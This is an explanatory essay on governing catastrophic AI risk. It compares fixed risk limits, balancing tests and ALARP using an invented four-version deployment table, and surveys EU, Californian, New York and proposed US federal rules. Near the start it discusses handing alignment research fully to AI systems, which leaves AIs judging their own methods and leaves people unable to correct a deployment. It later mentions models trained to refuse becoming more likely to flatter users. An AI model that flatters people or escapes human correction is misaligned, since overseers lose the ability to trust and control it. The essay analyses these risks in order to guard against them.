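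### False confidence

Alignment work may also persuade developers or governments that a system is safer than it is, so that they skip other precautions. Guest and colleagues called this the false sense of security problem. Suppose a system has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and AI-run research halves it to 1%. If the developer mistakes this for a tenfold reduction and drops a safeguard that had been cutting the risk to a third, the risk rises to 3%, even though the research was sound and useful.

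Their recommendations include outside audits, clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to correct a deployment that turns out to be unsafe. They were confident that, with these precautions, support for alignment work could be highly beneficial overall. Full deference makes all three harder to follow. Outside auditors might need AI to read the research, and could end up using a model with the same blind spots. The AIs would also be the main judges of whether their own methods would work on their successors. And once people have given up control, they may not be able to correct the deployment.

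A developer could get better evidence before it gives up any control. It could plant known flaws in a set of models, ask teams of people and separate teams of AIs to find them, and publish how many flaws each team missed and how many false alarms it raised. If the AIs found 90 of 100 flaws and the people found 60, the developer would have good reason to give the AIs more of the search. It would still need people to look for the kinds of flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

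## Fixed risk limits and balancing tests in law and engineering

An AI developer that weighs the risks and benefits of its own system also chooses how to weigh them. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have less freedom, because regulators decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and whether benefits can justify more risk.

A *fixed limit* is a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of the benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can't justify a higher risk by showing that its planes will deliver medicine.

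A *balancing test* lets benefits make up for risk. Laws often express it as a ban on "unreasonable" risk, since whether a risk is reasonable usually depends on what people gain by taking it and how burdensome it would be to avoid. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

British safety law sets a ceiling on risk that no operator may exceed. Below the ceiling, operators must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the British nuclear industry, a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that a plant will kill a given member of the public is unacceptable, while a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

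### One deployment under each rule

In this invented example, a developer can release any of four versions of a model. The figures are percentage points of catastrophic risk over a decade.

| Version | Risk added | Risk removed | Change in total | Fixed limit of 0.10 | Balancing test against no release | ALARP, ceiling of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: light filters | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | No | Yes | No |
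| B: better filters | 0.08 | 0.48 | −0.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: as B, with three more months of testing | 0.03 | 0.47 | −0.44 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: filters that block most professional work | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fixed limit rules out version A, although releasing A would be safer than releasing nothing. It allows B, although B could easily be improved. The balancing test allows all four versions because it compares each one only with releasing nothing. A better balancing test would require comparing the versions with each other and choosing C.

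Under ALARP, the developer has to move from B to C, because the extra testing prevents 0.05 points of risk and gives up only 0.01 points of protection. It doesn't have to move to D, because the protection lost would be 27 times the risk prevented. ALARP comes closest to the right comparison, which is between a system and the same system with stronger safeguards.

But regulators designed ALARP to weigh safety against money, time and effort. It is reasonable to make a company spend somewhat more than the break-even amount to save lives. The same bias toward safeguards can increase total risk when a safeguard leaves people more exposed to another catastrophe. If "grossly" means more than three times, the developer would have to adopt a safeguard that prevents 0.05 points of risk but gives up 0.10 points of protection against other risks, which raises the total. Some bias is still sensible, because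 promised protection often fails to materialize. If only half of it usually does, the safeguard gives up 0.05 points of protection instead of the promised 0.10, and total risk stays the same.

### Arguments for and against a fixed limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide, after finding a risk, that it is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes this harder. It also gives a company fewer numbers to adjust, because exaggerating the benefit doesn't help it meet the limit. Under a balancing test, the developer of version A could underestimate the 0.20 or exaggerate the 0.50, and outsiders would find the 0.50 harder to check.

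The company can still produce an artificially low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require separate assessors to judge each step towards a catastrophe, so that no single assessor controls the result. The limit also has to stay fixed, because a limit that a company can rewrite gives weak protection against the company's own motivated reasoning. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

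A fixed limit can also forbid a deployment that would lower overall risk. If A were the only version anyone could build, banning it would mean losing a 0.30-point reduction in risk. This is a serious objection if the forecast is right, but A lowers overall risk only if more than 40% of the promised reduction occurs. A regulator could allow for such cases by writing an emergency exception in advance and having someone other than the developer decide when it applies.

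There is also no agreement on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, which are among the looser ones, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Anthropic's August estimates for a novel-weapons catastrophe work out at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 a year. The lowest estimate is five times the acceptable British figure and the highest is twenty times the unacceptable one, for a disaster that would kill far more than 1,000 people. The comparison is imperfect, because people use an AI model all over the world and society may reasonably accept more risk from it than from one kind of freight. But it suggests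 that AI developers are asking society to tolerate much more risk than it accepts from other industries.

Koessler and colleagues don't think AI risk estimates are reliable enough for a strict rule. They recommend using risk limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and treating the limits as only one consideration in release decisions.

### Where benefits can enter

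Regulators can account for benefits when they set a fixed limit, by tolerating more risk from a more valuable activity. Once the limit is set, a company can't raise it by pointing to the merits of its own product.

Setting risk limits in proportion to benefits is difficult to do well. Shipping regulators estimated how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may miss much of what AI offers, such as fundamental scientific advances. It would be an even worse measure of catastrophes prevented, because developers aren't paid when their AI prevents a pandemic.

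Regulators can also let one risk offset another. US rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 15 in a million from each of the others would have broken the old rules but meets the new one. The operator can offset one danger of the launch against another, but not against the lives that a weather satellite on board might save. The case for weaker AI safeguards usually depends on counting outside benefits like those.

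### Who decides under AI law

The European Union and several American states have rules for frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed three major bills. The table shows the status of these rules and bills as of 4 December 2026.

| | Status | Who decides on release | Standard | Could a reduction in other risks count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025; voluntary | Developer, reporting to the AI Office | Developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | Not as an offset |
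| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | Its own published framework | Yes, if the framework allows it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 | Developer | Its own published framework | Yes, if the framework allows it |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Developer, with outside verification; government can block | No binding federal safety standards | Possibly |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government regulator | Approval before release | Depends on the regulator's test |
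| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government, with its own evaluators | Government safety standards | Depends on those standards |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Following the Code of Practice is one way to comply. The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allow a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks from its model are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

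CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own limit on acceptable risk but must set it in advance. They define the limit mainly by what the model can do. They must also justify it and leave a margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model's abilities or attackers who get round its safeguards. A developer can change the limit later, but must explain the change and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

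Under the Code, every systemic risk has to be acceptable on its own, and so does the overall risk. An AI developer, unlike a rocket operator, therefore can't offset a high risk of one kind with a low risk of another, such as a high biological risk with a low cyber risk. The developer has even less basis for counting its model's protection against unrelated dangers, because it has to estimate the harm the model might cause, not the harm it might prevent.

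As a partial exception, the Code lists the balance between attack and defence among the factors that affect risk. A developer could therefore argue that a model that helps defenders repair software makes a successful attack with that model less likely. This argument wouldn't work for a model that prevents natural pandemics. Benefits also affect the choice of safeguard, since the Code encourages precise methods that lower biological risk without needlessly blocking medical research.

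Under the Code, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with respect to a particular risk gets lighter treatment. For example, its developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk. The earlier model's risk must be acceptable, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know the earlier model in detail. In practice, the earlier model will usually have to be one of the developer's own, so developers can't use a careless rival's closed model as the standard. The weak point is that models already on sale when the Code came out can be used for comparison without having gone through the full assessment, unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

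The Code does allow a marginal-risk argument about theft. A developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the open model is better at every dangerous task, because a thief would gain nothing. But a closed model can be less capable overall and still be better at biology. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, a reading that compares only overall capability could exempt many closed models that are only a few months old.

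### American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. TechBriefly (2025) reports that they must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about severe incidents, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

SB 53 sets no maximum risk. A developer can legally weigh other catastrophes against those its own AI might cause if its framework allows this, as long as it follows the framework and describes the risks honestly. The law is firmer about baselines. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only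 from a rival's chatbot. The law's effect will depend on how California applies it, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York nearly adopted a balancing test. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Rules on these subjects don't require the state to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

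### Three federal bills

All three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most discretion to developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the version introduced in July would have outside verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the Secretary could also choose not to suspend a model, its benefits might influence the decision even without a formal balancing test. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, without the formal support of the Republican who co-led the original.

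Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. This could make it easier to argue openly for weaker safeguards, because the developer would have to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the release. But a regulator can also be too cautious, since the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will probably never hear that a model it rejected could have prevented one.

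The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "Unacceptably" could mean exceeding a fixed limit or failing a balancing test, depending on the safety standards that officials write.

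The bill would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials could then refuse to allow the full deference that Greenblatt and Stastny consider, even if a developer expected that deference to make AI safer. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and in that time the length of task that AI can complete would double five times at the rate METR measured.

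### Who owns the remaining risk

In safety-critical industries, the risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that developers should document everything they did to reduce the risk, from a system's design to its retirement. In its example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training can also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may accept that in return for the refusals.

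The same paper recognises that the severity of human extinction could appear infinite in a risk assessment, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. ALARP can do so only once someone has put a finite value on civilisation, because if the loss is infinite, no safeguard is ever disproportionately expensive and the developer could never stop adding them. That valuation is a strange thing to leave to a company's risk owner.

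The EU Code requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This makes clear whom to question after a failure, but the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe are outside the company and haven't accepted the risk.

The SAFE AI Act would shift more of the cost of harm to developers by making them liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability works less well for the largest harms. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer. Liability can also discourage a useful release, because the developer pays for the harm the model causes but receives nothing for the disasters it prevents.

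Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk limits. Until regulators do, the paper suggests requiring a developer whose risk estimate exceeds a limit to notify its board or a regulator, who could be given a veto. The managers who want to release the model would then not be the only people accepting the risk.
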